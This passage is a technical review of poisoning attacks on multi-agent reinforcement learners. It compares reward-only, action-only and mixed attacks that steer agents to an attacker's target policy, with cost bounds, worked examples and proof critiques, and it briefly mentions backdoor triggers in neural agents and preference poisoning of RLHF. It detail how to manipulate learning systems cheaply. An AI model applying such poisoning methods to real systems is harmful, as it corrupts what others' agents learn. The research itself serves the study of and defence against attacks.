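Vᵢ(target policy of i, others' policies) − Vᵢ(everyone's policies) = expected sum over steps of 1[agent i departs] · Rᵢ,ₕ(s, target)

If all target rewards are positive, the right-hand side is positive whenever the agent has some chance of departing from its target policy. The agent would then gain by always following that policy, even if a mediator coordinates the others. So no joint policy with departures can be a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, and the target policy is the only equilibrium of each kind (Theorem 7).

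The proof assumes that agents who follow the target policy can reach every state at every step, but the theorem does not state this condition. Without it, the equilibrium might not be unique, because nothing determines what agents would do in states they never reach. This does not affect the attacker, because under the mixed attack the agents visit only states that the target policy can reach, so they never depart from it in any other state.

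### The smallest target reward

Let Rmin be the smallest average reward that the target policy gives any agent in any state at any step. Theorem 8 says that if each agent's regret is at most R(T), then

Loss ≤ m R(T)/Rmin  and  Cost ≤ 2m R(T)/Rmin

These bounds follow from the general argument that bounds attack cost using regret, with Rmin as the gap and a cost of at most 2 per departure. An agent's regret equals the total target reward it has given up, because the target is its best policy whatever the other agents do.

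The bound on attack cost can be tightened. Replacing the action adds 1 to the cost, but cutting the reward to 0 adds only the reward itself, which on average equals the target reward the agent gave up. The reward cuts therefore add up to the agents' total regret, and the total cost is at most m R(T)(1 + 1/Rmin). For Rmin = 0.1, this lowers the bound from 20m R(T) to 11m R(T).

Both bounds grow without limit as Rmin approaches zero. In a one-step game with T = 10 million rounds and regret of √T, or about 3,200, each agent departs at most about 32,000 times if Rmin is 0.1, which is 0.3 percent of its choices. If Rmin is 0.001, the maximum is 3.2 million, or nearly a third. If Rmin is below about 0.0003, the maximum exceeds the number of rounds.

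The attack can fail completely when a target reward is zero. Suppose the attacker wants one player in rock-paper-scissors always to choose Rock and the other always to choose Paper, with rewards of 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. The first player gets 0 for Rock because it loses to Paper, and 0 for any other choice because the attacker sets that reward to 0. The player can therefore keep choosing at random without any regret, and the attacker has to replace two thirds of its choices throughout the game. Liu and Lai rule this out by assuming that every target reward is positive.

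This matters most for attackers who want to do harm, since an agent loses less by departing from a target that is worse for it. A small bonus for compliance would help, as it does in Ma and colleagues' boundary design. If an agent would otherwise gain nothing by complying, the attacker can add T^(−1/4) to its reward each time it complies. An agent with regret of √T then departs at most T^(3/4) times, and the bonuses total at most T^(3/4). The attacker could therefore still reach such harmful targets, but the attack cost would be of order T^(3/4) instead of √T.

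The size of Rmin also depends on how low a reward the attacker can report. In the three-state game, every joint action has an average reward of at least 0.1 in every state. An attacker who kept average rewards within that natural range could report no less than 0.1 for a departure. Mutual defection in s₂ also gives 0.1, so an agent there would be indifferent between defecting and departing.

### Both targets of the three-state game

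The reward-only attack failed on the always-defect target because an agent could cooperate in s₁, accept a reward of 0, and usually reach the rich state s₃. Under the mixed attack, the environment carries out mutual defection even if the agent cooperates, so the agent still has only a 10 percent chance of reaching s₃. An agent that cooperates in s₁ and defects afterwards gives up 0.2 in s₁ and averages 0 + 0.18 = 0.18 in total, compared with 0.38 for defecting throughout.

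The table shows the average reward for complying in each state under both targets, and the resulting limits for two agents. The reward for departing is always 0.

| | Always defect | Cooperate in s₁ and s₂, defect in s₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for complying in s₁ | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward for complying in s₂ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reward for complying in s₃ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rmin | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Limit on departures | 20R(T) | 2.2R(T) |
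| Limit on cost, Theorem 8 | 40R(T) | 4.4R(T) |
| Limit on cost, without the slack | 22R(T) | 4.2R(T) |

If R(T) were √T, then over 10 million episodes the agents would depart from the first target at most about 89,000 times and from the second at most about 9,900 times, out of 40 million choices. The attack would cost at most about 98,000 and 19,000, respectively. Any reward-only attack with fixed rules would cost at least 1.1 million for the first target, and that minimum grows in proportion to T.

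For the second target, the limits are nine times lower than those for the η-gap and d-portion attacks, but an attacker who changed only rewards could do about as well if they knew the transition probabilities. The main advantage of changing actions too is that the attacker doesn't need to know those probabilities.

### The three attacks compared

| | η-gap | d-portion | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Rewards | Actions | Both |
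| Required knowledge | Target policy, its average rewards and the range of average rewards in the game | Target policy, all rewards and transition probabilities | Target policy |
| Condition on the target | Pays every agent at least η + (H − h)Δ_R at step h | In every state, some joint action is worse for every agent; the cost bound also needs large gaps at early steps | Pays every agent more than 0 |
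| Whose signals change when one agent departs | Possibly everyone's | Possibly everyone's | Only that agent's |
| Limit on loss | m R(T)/η | 2m² R(T)/Δmin | m R(T)/Rmin |
| Limit on cost | m² R(T)/η | 2m³ R(T)/Δmin | 2m R(T)/Rmin |
| Increase in cost limit from 2 to 10 agents | 25 times | 125 times | 5 times |

(The d-portion limits are as Liu and Lai state them. Correcting the proof can double both.)

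The upper bound on the mixed attack's cost grows only linearly with the number of agents, because the attacker doesn't alter the actions or rewards of agents that follow the target policy, and the penalty for deviating doesn't shrink as agents are added. In the last row, regret and the relevant gap are held fixed. But Rmin is a minimum over all agents, so adding one agent that gets low rewards under the target policy can raise the bound for the whole group.

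The mixed attack also places a far weaker condition on the target policy. The d-portion attack doesn't work when players have opposed interests, but the mixed attack can make both players in rock-paper-scissors choose Rock, since a tie gives each of them a reward of 0.5. In the six-step can-collecting problem, no target policy meets the η-gap condition. The mixed attack can install any target policy there, because every action has an average reward of at least 0.2 and Rmin is therefore at least 0.2.

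The mixed attack also requires less of the learners, since they need low regret only in the post-attack game, where the hardness results of Foster and colleagues do not rule it out. One suitable learner is the algorithm in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*. According to *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024), this algorithm's distance from equilibrium shrinks like K^(−1/4) over K episodes. After 10 million episodes this factor is about 0.018. With Rmin = 0.1, this rate allows each agent about 0.18 departures per episode, ignoring constant factors.

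### Tests on V-learning agents

Liu and Lai ran all three attacks on two V-learning agents in the three-state game, for 10 million episodes per run. When the target was always to defect, the mixed attack's cost and loss grew more slowly than T, while those of the other two attacks grew in proportion to T. When the target was to cooperate in s₁ and s₂ and defect in s₃, the cost and loss of all three attacks grew more slowly than T.

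V-learning does not have low regret in general, but the mixed attack does not need it to, because only the immediate reward separates the actions in each state. Liu and Lai use this to show that each agent departs at most

(40/Rmin) √(H⁵ S A K ι)

times in expectation, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions per agent and ι a logarithmic term, which is about 24 here if the guarantee may fail with probability 1 percent. They derive this limit for a black-box attack whose second phase is identical to the mixed attack.

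The formula confirms that departures grow like √K, but its upper limit is too loose to tell us much about a run of this length. For the second target, the limit is about 9.5 million departures per agent in 20 million choices. For the always-defect target, it is 86 million, which is more than the number of choices, and it becomes informative only after about 200 million episodes. The evidence that the attack works well within 10 million episodes therefore comes from the simulations.

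The comparison with the other two attacks is less conclusive than it looks. For the always-defect target, the d-portion attack needs a joint action worse than the target, but s₁ and s₂ have none, and the η-gap rule would produce negative rewards. Liu and Lai do not explain how they adapted the two rules, so it is unclear what the linear growth measures. Reward-only attacks with fixed rules cannot avoid linear growth, but an action-only attacker can, by using a bonus that shrinks as the run gets longer.

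The second target is easy to reach because it is already a Nash equilibrium of the game without an attack. Agents left alone would learn to cooperate in s₁ and s₂. The attacker only has to move them from mutual cooperation to mutual defection in s₃, which lowers their reward there from 1 to 0.9.

In Liu and Lai's only other test, with three can-collecting robots, the mixed attack's cost and loss also grew slowly. Neither test varies the number of agents within one game, so the predicted dependence on m remains untested.

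Both problems are tiny. V-learning keeps a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step. That means 48 for each robot, and it is impossible if the state is a camera image. The mixed attack has no such limit, since the attacker only needs to compare each action with the target, and the argument from regret to attack cost does not depend on the number of states. But the learners that people use in large problems lack a regret guarantee. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues go beyond small tables, but only for a single learner and only with reward changes.

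The biggest gap in the research concerns neural networks. A network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so a false zero could extend the attacker's influence to other states or make it less precise. The closest evidence is *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains a single neural-network agent to obey the attacker whenever a hidden trigger appears. It proves that earlier attacks can fail when false rewards must stay within limits, so its attack also manipulates actions that lead to high returns, and the two kinds of change again complement each other. For teams of networks, the training-time attack by Wu and colleagues in *Model and Method* does not settle the question, because they did not try to install a chosen policy. Few papers study such attacks on multiple agents. A literature review in *Efficient Preference Poisoning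 Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites two, one of them Liu and Lai's, compared with about a dozen on single learners.

The simulated agents also do not check for attacks. An agent given the transition probabilities of the three-state game could detect the always-defect attack quickly. If it cooperates in s₁, it should reach s₂ 10 percent of the time, but under attack it does so 90 percent of the time. The probability of this happening three times in a row is 0.1 percent without the attack and 73 percent with it. V-learning cannot detect the attack this way because it does not record which actions lead to which states.

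### Access to every agent

The mixed attack requires control over the actions and rewards of every agent, which is a strong assumption. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents often compute their rewards internally, where an outsider cannot change them. Their attacker instead controls another agent and uses that agent's behaviour to steer the victim.

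Attacking through another agent needs much less access but also achieves less. In one example from Mohammadi and colleagues, the victim earns 1 if it matches the other agent's action, r if it does nothing and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants it to do nothing. If the controlled agent chooses evenly between two actions, the victim earns 0.5 on average for trying to match it. The controlled agent can't push that reward any lower, so the attack fails unless r is above 0.5. The mixed attack would work for any positive r. Mohammadi and colleagues also prove that even deciding whether an attack through another agent can succeed is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that always gives the answer.

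However, an attacker may not need access to all the agents. Liu and Lai do not consider partial access, but their argument works for one agent at a time. If the attacker controls only agent 1's rewards and actions, agent 1 still loses its whole reward whenever it departs from the target, and its choices have no effect on the next state. Agent 2 in effect plays with a partner that follows the target from the first episode. Whether agent 2 also follows the target depends on its own interests.

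This is enough for the second target in the three-state game. When agent 1 follows the target, the genuine rewards alone make agent 2 lose 0.5 by departing in s₁ or s₂ and 0.4 in s₃. Agent 2 therefore departs at most 2.5R(T) times, at no cost to the attacker. Agent 1 loses at least 0.5 per departure, so it departs at most 2R(T) times, at a cost of at most 4R(T), slightly less than the 4.2R(T) limit for attacking both agents.

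It is not enough for the always-defect target, because agent 2 does best by cooperating in s₁ and s₂ and defecting only in s₃, and therefore departs from the target in every episode. So the attacker needs access to the agents that the target would harm, or at least to those that could do better by departing from it.

When agents share what they learn, an attacker can more easily influence the whole group through one member. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a group that repeatedly chooses among the same actions and pools its reward observations. The attacker sees everyone's rewards but falsifies only one agent's. Whenever that agent picks a non-target action, the attacker lowers its reward enough to bring the group's average for that action below the target's. The total cost is proportional to the number of actions times log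 T and doesn't depend on the number of agents. But the false reports have to outweigh all the honest ones, so in a large group a single report may need to be far outside the normal range.

Sharing can also hinder the attacker. An agent that lacks the target action must keep choosing other actions, and the group keeps learning from its honest reports how good those actions are. Zuo and colleagues give a two-agent example in which the attacker then has to falsify rewards at a cost proportional to T.

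The attacker also needs reliable access. Suppose the mixed attacker misses some departures at random, so that the agent's own action goes through and earns its true reward. With always-defect as the target, an agent that cooperates in s₁ and defects afterwards averages 0.18 if caught and 1.32 if not, compared with 0.38 for complying. The target therefore remains an equilibrium only if the attacker catches more than about 82 percent of these departures.

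## Attacking without knowing the best target in advance

The mixed attack needs a target policy, but an attacker may know only what it wants to gain. In this case, which Liu and Lai call black-box, the attacker has to discover which joint policy benefits it most.

The best target can be hard to guess even in a small game. Suppose the attacker wants the second and third can-collecting robots to earn as little as possible, all three robots have high batteries, and two night-time steps remain. The attacker does better by making all three search first, even though a robot earns 0.5 by searching along with the other two and only 0.4 by waiting. Searching at night runs a battery down with probability 0.7, and the attacker can then limit that robot to 0.2 in the last step instead of 0.4. The second and third robots therefore earn an average of 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.76 each, compared with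 0.8 if they wait twice. With the daytime probability of 0.3, searching first would give them 0.84, so waiting would be the better target.

In Liu and Lai's approximate mixed attack, the attacker explores for τ episodes to find a target policy. It then runs the mixed attack for the remaining K − τ episodes, using the best policy it has found as the target.

### Taking over every action

During exploration, the attacker ignores the agents' choices and sends its own joint actions to the environment. This turns the game into a single-player problem in which each joint action counts as one action. The attacker then only needs to find the policy with the highest expected reward, without considering equilibria. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same simplification to explore two-player games.

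For every state s, joint action a and step h, Liu and Lai's Algorithm 1 records the number of visits N, the attacker's average reward R̂ and how often each next state followed. Before each episode it works backward from the last step and computes two estimates of the attacker's future reward:

upper Q(s, a) = min( R̂(s, a) + average upper value of the next state + B(N), H )

lower Q(s, a) = max( R̂(s, a) + average lower value of the next state − B(N), 0 )

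The margin for error is B(N) = (H√S + 1) √(log(2AHτ/δ) / (2N)), where S is the number of states, A the number of joint actions and δ a small probability of failure. Quadrupling the number of visits, N, roughly halves the margin. A joint action the attacker has never tried keeps the widest possible range, from 0 to H.

In each state the attacker picks the joint action with the highest upper estimate. Either that action is good, or the attacker has overestimated it and trying it will bring the estimate down.

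With high probability, the upper value at the start of an episode is at least the best policy's reward, and the lower value is at most the current policy's reward. The difference is therefore an upper bound on how much reward the attacker would lose by using the current policy instead of the best one. The algorithm adds to this difference an allowance for uncertainty about the starting state, and returns the policy with the smallest total.

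Meanwhile, every agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. V-learning starts with the highest possible value estimate, H + 1 − h at step h, and constant rewards of 1 keep it there. The loss that each agent passes to its bandit algorithm is then (h − 1)/H for every action. No action gains an advantage on average, so the agents leave the exploration phase without a learned preference that the attacker would have to undo.

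The inflated value estimates do little harm afterwards. Under the mixed attack, an agent's choice does not affect the next state, so an error in the next state's value does not favour one action over another. V-learning also quickly reduces the weight of old data. Its learning rate at the t-th visit to a state is (H + 1)/(H + t), which gives the first t′ of t visits a combined weight of about (t′/t)^(H+1). In a six-step game, the exploration data carry less than 1 percent of the weight once the number of visits has doubled.

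### How long to explore

The margins shrink like 1/√N, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. Over τ episodes, the differences between upper and lower values therefore add up to order √τ, so the smallest of them is at most of order 1/√τ. Lemma 1 gives the constants. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the chosen target falls short of the best policy by at most

2H²S √(2A log(2SAHτ/δ) / τ)

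per episode, measured in the attacker's reward.

The attacker pays for this shortfall in every later episode, which adds up to order K/√τ. Exploration itself costs order τ. Leaving out constants, the attacker wants to minimise τ + K/√τ. The derivative, 1 − K/(2τ^(3/2)), is zero at τ = (K/2)^(2/3), and Liu and Lai use K^(2/3), which is of the same order. For 10 million episodes the balance looks like this:

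| Exploration τ | Share of the run | K/√τ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,162 (√K) | 0.03 percent | 177,828 | 180,990 |
| 46,416 (K^(2/3)) | 0.46 percent | 46,416 | 92,832 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 percent | 10,000 | 1,010,000 |

Theorem 9 combines these two terms with the departures of V-learning agents during the attack phase:

Missed reward ≤ Hτ + (40m/Rmin) √(H⁹ASKι) + 2H²SK √(2Aι/τ)

Cost ≤ 2mHτ + (80/Rmin) √(H⁵ASKι)

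Here Rmin is again the smallest average reward any agent gets under the target, and ι is log(mHSAK/δ). The theorem uses A throughout, but the terms with Rmin depend on the size of one agent's action set, and the last term of the first bound depends on the number of joint actions. With τ = K^(2/3), both bounds are of order K^(2/3). The policy that V-learning outputs after training also falls short of the attacker's best policy by at most order K^(−1/3) per episode.

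Only the missed reward contains the term K/√τ. An attacker concerned only with cost could explore for √K episodes and keep its cost at order √K, as in the gray-box case, but its missed reward would be of order K^(3/4). At 10 million episodes, K^(2/3) is about 15 times √K, which is a rough measure of the benefit of knowing the target in advance.

The exponent 2/3 is typical of methods that explore first and then commit. *Regret Minimization in Partially Observable Linear Quadratic Control* (2020) derives it from the same balance for a controller that first experiments on an unknown system. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) proves that a decision maker who tests several treatments and then sticks with one has a worst-case loss of at least order n^(2/3) over n subjects, and that this loss grows in proportion to n if the length of the test cannot depend on n. An attacker that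 does not know how long the agents will keep learning has the same problem, because a fixed τ leaves a fixed shortfall in every episode. The attacker could explore again, for longer, each time the run doubles in length. V-learning would probably adapt to a new target because it forgets quickly.

A decision maker can improve on the 2/3 exponent by mixing the two phases. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes one such method, successive elimination, which tries all actions, drops the clearly bad ones and tests the rest for longer. But when an attacker overrides the agents, every change adds to the attack cost, even if the policy being tested is excellent. To reduce that cost, the attacker could make the agents learn each candidate policy in turn and measure the resulting reward. However, no-regret learners can react late to a change in incentives, so they may stay with the first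 candidate long after the attacker has switched. Liu and Lai's results leave open whether a better schedule could get below K^(2/3), since they prove no lower bound for this case.

### Two other attackers with something to learn

Whether an attacker needs to explore depends on its tools as well as its goal. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study an attacker that knows the target policy but not the environment's rewards or transition probabilities, and that can change only the rewards of a single learner. A mixed attacker in that position could start at once, but one limited to changing rewards first has to find out how large its penalties must be.

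The attacker spends the first T₁ of its T episodes giving false rewards that make the target policy look best, and uses the episodes in which the agents follow that policy to estimate its true value. It then switches to fixed penalties for departing from the policy. Excluding the first stage, the cost is of order √(T·T₁) + T/√T₁. A longer first stage shrinks the second term by improving the estimates, but increases the first because the attacker also falsifies the rewards for target actions during that stage and has to compensate later. The two terms are equal at T₁ = √T, which gives a total of order T^(3/4), or about 178,000 for 10 million episodes before constants. This guarantee assumes a particular type of learner and that the first stage succeeds.

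In Zhang and colleagues' method, the planner knows the game but starts paying players before it has worked out the best equilibrium. It runs a no-regret algorithm from the start rather than exploring first, adjusting its recommendations after every round and using payments to steer players to follow them. Over T rounds, the average payment per round shrinks like T^(−1/6), compared with T^(−1/4) when the planner is given the equilibrium in advance. Ignoring constant factors, total payments over 10 million rounds are about 681,000 instead of 178,000.

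### The number of joint actions

Exploration gets much harder as the number of agents grows. If each of m agents has two actions, there are 2^m joint actions: 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. By Lemma 1, the attacker has to increase exploration in proportion to the number of joint actions to keep the shortfall the same.

In the robot problem, the number of states also doubles with each robot, and the shortfall is proportional to that number. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the required exploration is therefore proportional to S²A, which is 8^m for m robots. Going from three robots to ten multiplies it by about two million. If the attacker instead rebalances the two phases, the best τ is proportional to (S²A)^(1/3) K^(2/3), so exploration and remaining loss both double with each extra robot.

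V-learning avoids this growth because each agent tracks only its own actions. The black-box attacker therefore has a harder learning problem than its victims, partly because Algorithm 1 is general and treats every joint action as unrelated to the others. A robot's reward depends on how many robots search, not on which ones, so an attacker that knew this could learn from far fewer episodes.

An attacker with several possible goals can use the same exploration for all of them. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) explore a single-player environment without a reward function and can then compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. Their method needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes for an error of ε, times a factor that depends on H. For an attacker who controls a whole group, A would be the number of joint actions, so the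 number of episodes would still grow with it.

### The recycling robots

Liu and Lai tested the approximate attack on the three can-collecting robots for 10 million episodes, once to maximise the first robot's reward and once to minimise the rewards of the other two.

For the first goal, the other two robots should never search. The first robot averages 0.5 if all three search, 0.65 if one other does and 1.1 if it searches alone. (The last figure lies outside the model's range of 0 to 1, and the Gaussian noise that Liu and Lai add can push individual rewards further out, so the test does not quite fit the theory.)

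The experiments compared the approximate attack with an ordinary mixed attack that was given the right target. Against V-learning agents, the cost and loss of both attacks grew more slowly than T, and the approximate attack performed nearly as well as the ordinary one.

Theorem 9 contributes nothing to this result at 10 million episodes. With three robots and six steps, the largest possible cost, 2mT, is 360 million. Robots with low batteries average 0.2 or 0.3, so Rmin is at most 0.3. Taking that value, eight states, two actions per robot and δ = 0.01, ι is about 26.4 and the cost bound has these two parts:

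- exploration: 2 × 3 × 6 × 46,416 ≈ 1.7 million
- attack phase: (80/0.3) × √(6⁵ × 2 × 8 × 10⁷ × 26.4) ≈ 1.53 billion

The total is more than four times the largest possible cost. The true bound is higher, because the proof uses a count of one agent's departures and omits the factor m from the total cost. With that factor restored, the attack phase comes to about 4.6 billion, and the bound falls below the largest possible cost only after about two billion episodes.

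The guarantee on the attacker's reward is even weaker. Theorem 9 limits the missed reward to about 83 billion, but an attacker that failed in every episode would miss only about 60 million. Without an unnecessary factor of H in the proof, the limit would still be about 14 billion. Lemma 1 alone allows the chosen target to fall short by 50 per episode, when the largest possible shortfall is about 6.

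Including the constants also changes the recommended exploration time. Minimising the exploration terms of the loss bound then gives a τ of about 4.7 million, nearly half the run, rather than 46,416.

The simulated attack did well despite this, and it is not obvious why. With 46,416 episodes spread evenly over the 64 pairs of state and joint action, the attacker would visit each pair about 725 times at each step. This would give a margin B(N) of about 2.1, more than twice the difference between the best and worst average rewards in a single step. Margins from later steps add up, so every upper estimate in the first four of the six steps would still be at the cap of 6, and the algorithm could not distinguish good joint actions from bad ones. Liu and Lai do not state the τ they used in this test. A much longer exploration phase would have raised the cost above that of the ordinary mixed attack,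 so they probably used smaller margins than the proof requires.

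## How the cost compares with attacking a single learner

Rangi and colleagues proposed the mixed attack in 2022 for a single learner. For any learner with regret of order √T, the number of changed actions and the total size of the reward changes are both of order √T divided by the smallest average reward under the target policy. Liu and Lai's bound for a group of m agents, 2mR(T)/Rmin, is this result summed over the agents, since the attacker in effect faces m separate learners. The other attacks do not extend as directly from one learner to a group.

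### Failures that do not need a second agent

Rangi and colleagues also proved that an attack can fail if it changes only rewards or only actions. Their example has two states and two steps, and in either state the learner can stay or switch. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, while switching always gives 1. The attacker wants the learner always to stay.

A learner that starts in the first state and follows the target earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches first and then stays, it earns 0.6 in the second step plus the reward for switching. An attacker that changes only rewards can cut the reward for switching to 0 but no further, so switching still earns 0.1 more than following the target. An attacker that changes only actions can replace the switch with a stay, but both choices then earn 0.5, so the learner has no reason to prefer the target.

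The attacks in Liu and Lai's multi-agent games fail for the same reasons, not because there is a second agent. In their three-state game, the reward-only attacker falls short by 0.44 instead of 0.1, and in their one-step game, the action-only attacker can again produce only a tie.

The single-learner example depends on where episodes start. Rangi and colleagues' attacker is not allowed to interfere with a target action, which is stricter than a low cost requires. If every episode began in the first state, a learner that always stayed would never see the second. The attacker could then lower the reward for staying in the second state from 0.6 to 0.1 at almost no cost, and switching would earn at most 0.1 in total. The obstacle exists only if some episodes start in the second state, where complying learners regularly collect the 0.6.

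With no limit on false rewards, an attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone. Rangi and colleagues' attacker estimates average rewards from the learner's play, then applies the same penalty as the η-gap attack, made slightly larger to allow for errors in the estimates. This increase raises the cost by a factor of about √(log T). Liu and Lai describe the η-gap attack only for an attacker that knows the rewards in advance, but the single-learner version suggests that this knowledge is not essential.

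### A test for cheap reward attacks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, in their April 2026 paper, turn the question of when reward changes are cheap into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. In their environments, known features describe each combination of state and action, and the average reward is a weighted sum of these features. The program looks for false weights that achieve the largest possible gap, ε*, under three conditions:

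- In every state that a complying learner can reach, the target action leads to a total reward at least ε* higher than any other action.
- In those states, the reward for the target action stays as it was.
- The weights stay within a size limit.

According to their theorem, an attacker can install the target cheaply if and only if ε* is positive. For Rangi and colleagues' example they give ε* = −0.1, which is the shortfall calculated above. (This value assumes that false rewards cannot be negative. The size limit on the weights would by itself allow a reward of −1 for switching, and ε* would then be positive.)

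Features matter because they link the rewards of different actions. Suppose there is one step and one feature, which is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative, and the true weight is 1. The target's reward is 0.5 and the alternative's is 1. If the attacker doesn't change the target's reward, the weight has to stay at 1, so the alternative's reward also stays at 1. Reporting a reward of 0 for the alternative would not help, because a learner that fits this model would lower its estimate of the weight but still prefer the alternative as long as the estimate was positive.

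The theorem also classes ε* = 0 as a high-cost case, which is doubtful because the proof for this case considers only attackers that leave the target action's reward unchanged. When the target action has the lowest possible reward, such an attacker can only make the alternatives equally bad. Ma and colleagues' boundary design handles this case by adding a small, shrinking bonus to the target action's reward, at a total cost of order T^(3/4).

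The single-learner test can also quickly rule out targets for a group. If all the other agents follow the target, the remaining agent faces a single-learner problem. When ε* is negative in that problem, low-cost reward changes cannot make the target an equilibrium. For the always-defect target in the three-state game, ε* is 0.38 − 0.82 = −0.44. A positive ε* for every agent would not be enough to show that the attack works, because other equilibria could still exist.

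Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. The attacker wanted a car to climb the wrong hill, a robot to run backwards, and a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. A neural network first learned features that made each task roughly linear. The attacker reached its goal in 97 to 100 percent of cases where the test predicted a low-cost attack, and failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases where it predicted a high-cost one. A "robust" verdict was therefore wrong about one time in ten.

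Whether a task is classed as vulnerable or robust also depends on the learned features. Their training is partly random, so the result for the same task could change from one run to another.

### Finding the worst action during play

Liu and Lai (2021) study attacks that change only the actions of a single learner. They assume that every state has an action worse than the target action, if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. An attacker that knows the game can replace every action that departs from the target policy with the worst action in that state. The number of changed actions is then at most R(T)/Δmin, where R(T) is the learner's regret and Δmin is the smallest difference in value, over all states, between the target action and the worst one.

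The LCB-H attack does the same without knowing the game. If the learner chooses the target action, the attacker leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker carries out the target action with probability 1 − 1/H. With probability 1/H, it carries out the action that could plausibly be the worst, which is the one with the lowest lower confidence bound (LCB). After each episode, the attacker updates its estimate of each action's value.

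When a learner departs from the target policy, the attacker punishes it with probability only 1/H and otherwise substitutes the target action. To learn what an action is worth, the attacker needs episodes that follow the target policy from then on, and these would be rare if it punished every departure. It corrects for the substitutions by multiplying the episode's weight by H/(H − 1) for each one, and it gives zero weight to an episode that includes a later punishment. At most H − 1 steps remain, so the weight never exceeds e (about 2.7), and no single episode can distort the estimates much.

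In exchange, the learner loses only Δmin/H on average by departing, which makes the main part of the cost bound H times larger. Learning the worst actions adds a term of order SAH⁴ log T / Δmin², with S states and A actions. This term is much smaller than the K^(2/3) exploration cost in the black-box attack on a group, because the LCB-H attacker already has its target and experiments only when the learner departs anyway.

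### Logarithmic cost and √T

Liu and Lai proved that the cost of the LCB-H attack grows only like log T against UCB-H, a version of Q-learning that adds an exploration bonus to its estimates. This looks like a different kind of result from Rangi and colleagues' √T, since for 10 billion steps log T is about 23 and √T is 100,000.

The two rates are compatible because they come from different bounds on the learner's regret. A regret bound of order √T holds for every environment, including those where the best action is barely better than the next. In a fixed environment with a clear gap between the two, many learners have much lower regret. For example, Liu and Lai cite a bound for UCB-H of order log T divided by the gap. The attack cost is roughly the regret divided by the gap, so it grows as √T or log T depending on which bound applies.

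The table gives the approximate number of departures under each guarantee, ignoring constants, for a one-step problem with two actions and 10 million rounds.

| Gap between the actions | √T / gap | log T / gap² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 316,000 | 161,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 million | 16 million |

A learner with both guarantees departs at most as many times as the smaller figure in each row. For the smallest gap, the logarithmic formula exceeds the number of rounds, so only the √T figure is useful. But for any fixed gap, the logarithmic figure becomes the smaller one once the run is long enough. Rangi and colleagues also show that a cost of order √T is sometimes necessary, but their argument uses a learner designed to withstand tampering, which UCB-H is not.

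Liu and Lai's bound for UCB-H contains a factor of H¹⁰, which is 10 billion for the ten-step episodes in their tests. The tests ran for 10 billion steps, so the bound places no useful limit on the attack's cost in them. In these tests, a learner moved around a ring of ten states with five possible actions. The cost grew like log T for UCB-H and two other standard learners, and the LCB-H attack did almost as well as an attacker that knew the game.

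### What additional agents change

An attacker facing a single learner only has to make the target policy best by some margin, because the learner settles on its best policy. With a group, which settles on an equilibrium, the attacker has to make the target the only equilibrium. This is why the d-portion attack punishes departures less severely when some agents comply. With one agent, it would punish half of all departures, whereas the 2021 attack can safely punish every one. Its cost limit would be 2R(T)/Δmin, twice that of the 2021 attack.

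The d-portion attack's condition on later gaps also has no counterpart in the single-learner case, because a single learner that follows the target policy from a given step onward gets exactly the future rewards the attacker planned for.

The condition on the target is also harder to meet with several learners. For a single learner, the target must not be the worst option in any state, whereas for several, some joint action must be worse than the target for every learner at once.

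An attacker who needs all agents to comply at the same step succeeds less often as the group grows. If each agent independently follows the target 99 percent of the time, ten agents all comply in about 90 percent of steps, and 50 agents all comply in only about 60 percent.

The next table compares the cost limits, assuming the same regret and the same gaps for one agent as for many.

| Changes | One learner | m agents | Ten agents compared with one |
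|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and actions | 2R(T)/Rmin | 2m R(T)/Rmin | 10 times |
| Rewards only (η-gap) | R(T)/η | m² R(T)/η | 100 times |
| Actions only | R(T)/Δmin | 2m³ R(T)/Δmin | 2,000 times |

Ten agents also make ten times as many choices, so the mixed attack's cost per choice is no higher than with one learner. The other two rows give upper limits on the cost of particular attacks, and a better-designed attack may have a lower cost. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, punishing the two players separately required changing at most 2R(T) actions.

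The single-learner limits also depend on assumptions that are more likely to hold. Many standard algorithms have regret of order √T in any environment with finitely many states and actions. In a group, the other agents' learning can make low regret very hard to achieve, and only the mixed attack removes this difficulty.

### Poisoning a shared data set

The costs so far are for agents that learn during play. In offline learning, the agents study a fixed record of past games, and the attacker alters the rewards in that record once. In their 2022 paper on offline poisoning, Wu and colleagues measure the cost as the total size of these changes, including changes to rewards for actions the agents would never choose themselves.

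Their attacker makes each agent's target action strictly dominant. Whatever the other agents do, the target action's average reward in the altered data must exceed that of any alternative by at least a margin ι. Finding the smallest total change that meets this condition is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If rewards can range from −b to b, a solution exists whenever ι is at most 2b, because the attacker can report b for every target action and −b for every other action.

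Because cautious learners allow for sampling error, the attacker has to make the lowest plausible reward for the target action exceed the highest plausible reward for any other. In games with several steps, the program applies the same requirement to total future rewards, working backward from the last step.

Wu and colleagues use a small game to show that treating the agents as separate learners can waste effort:

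| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
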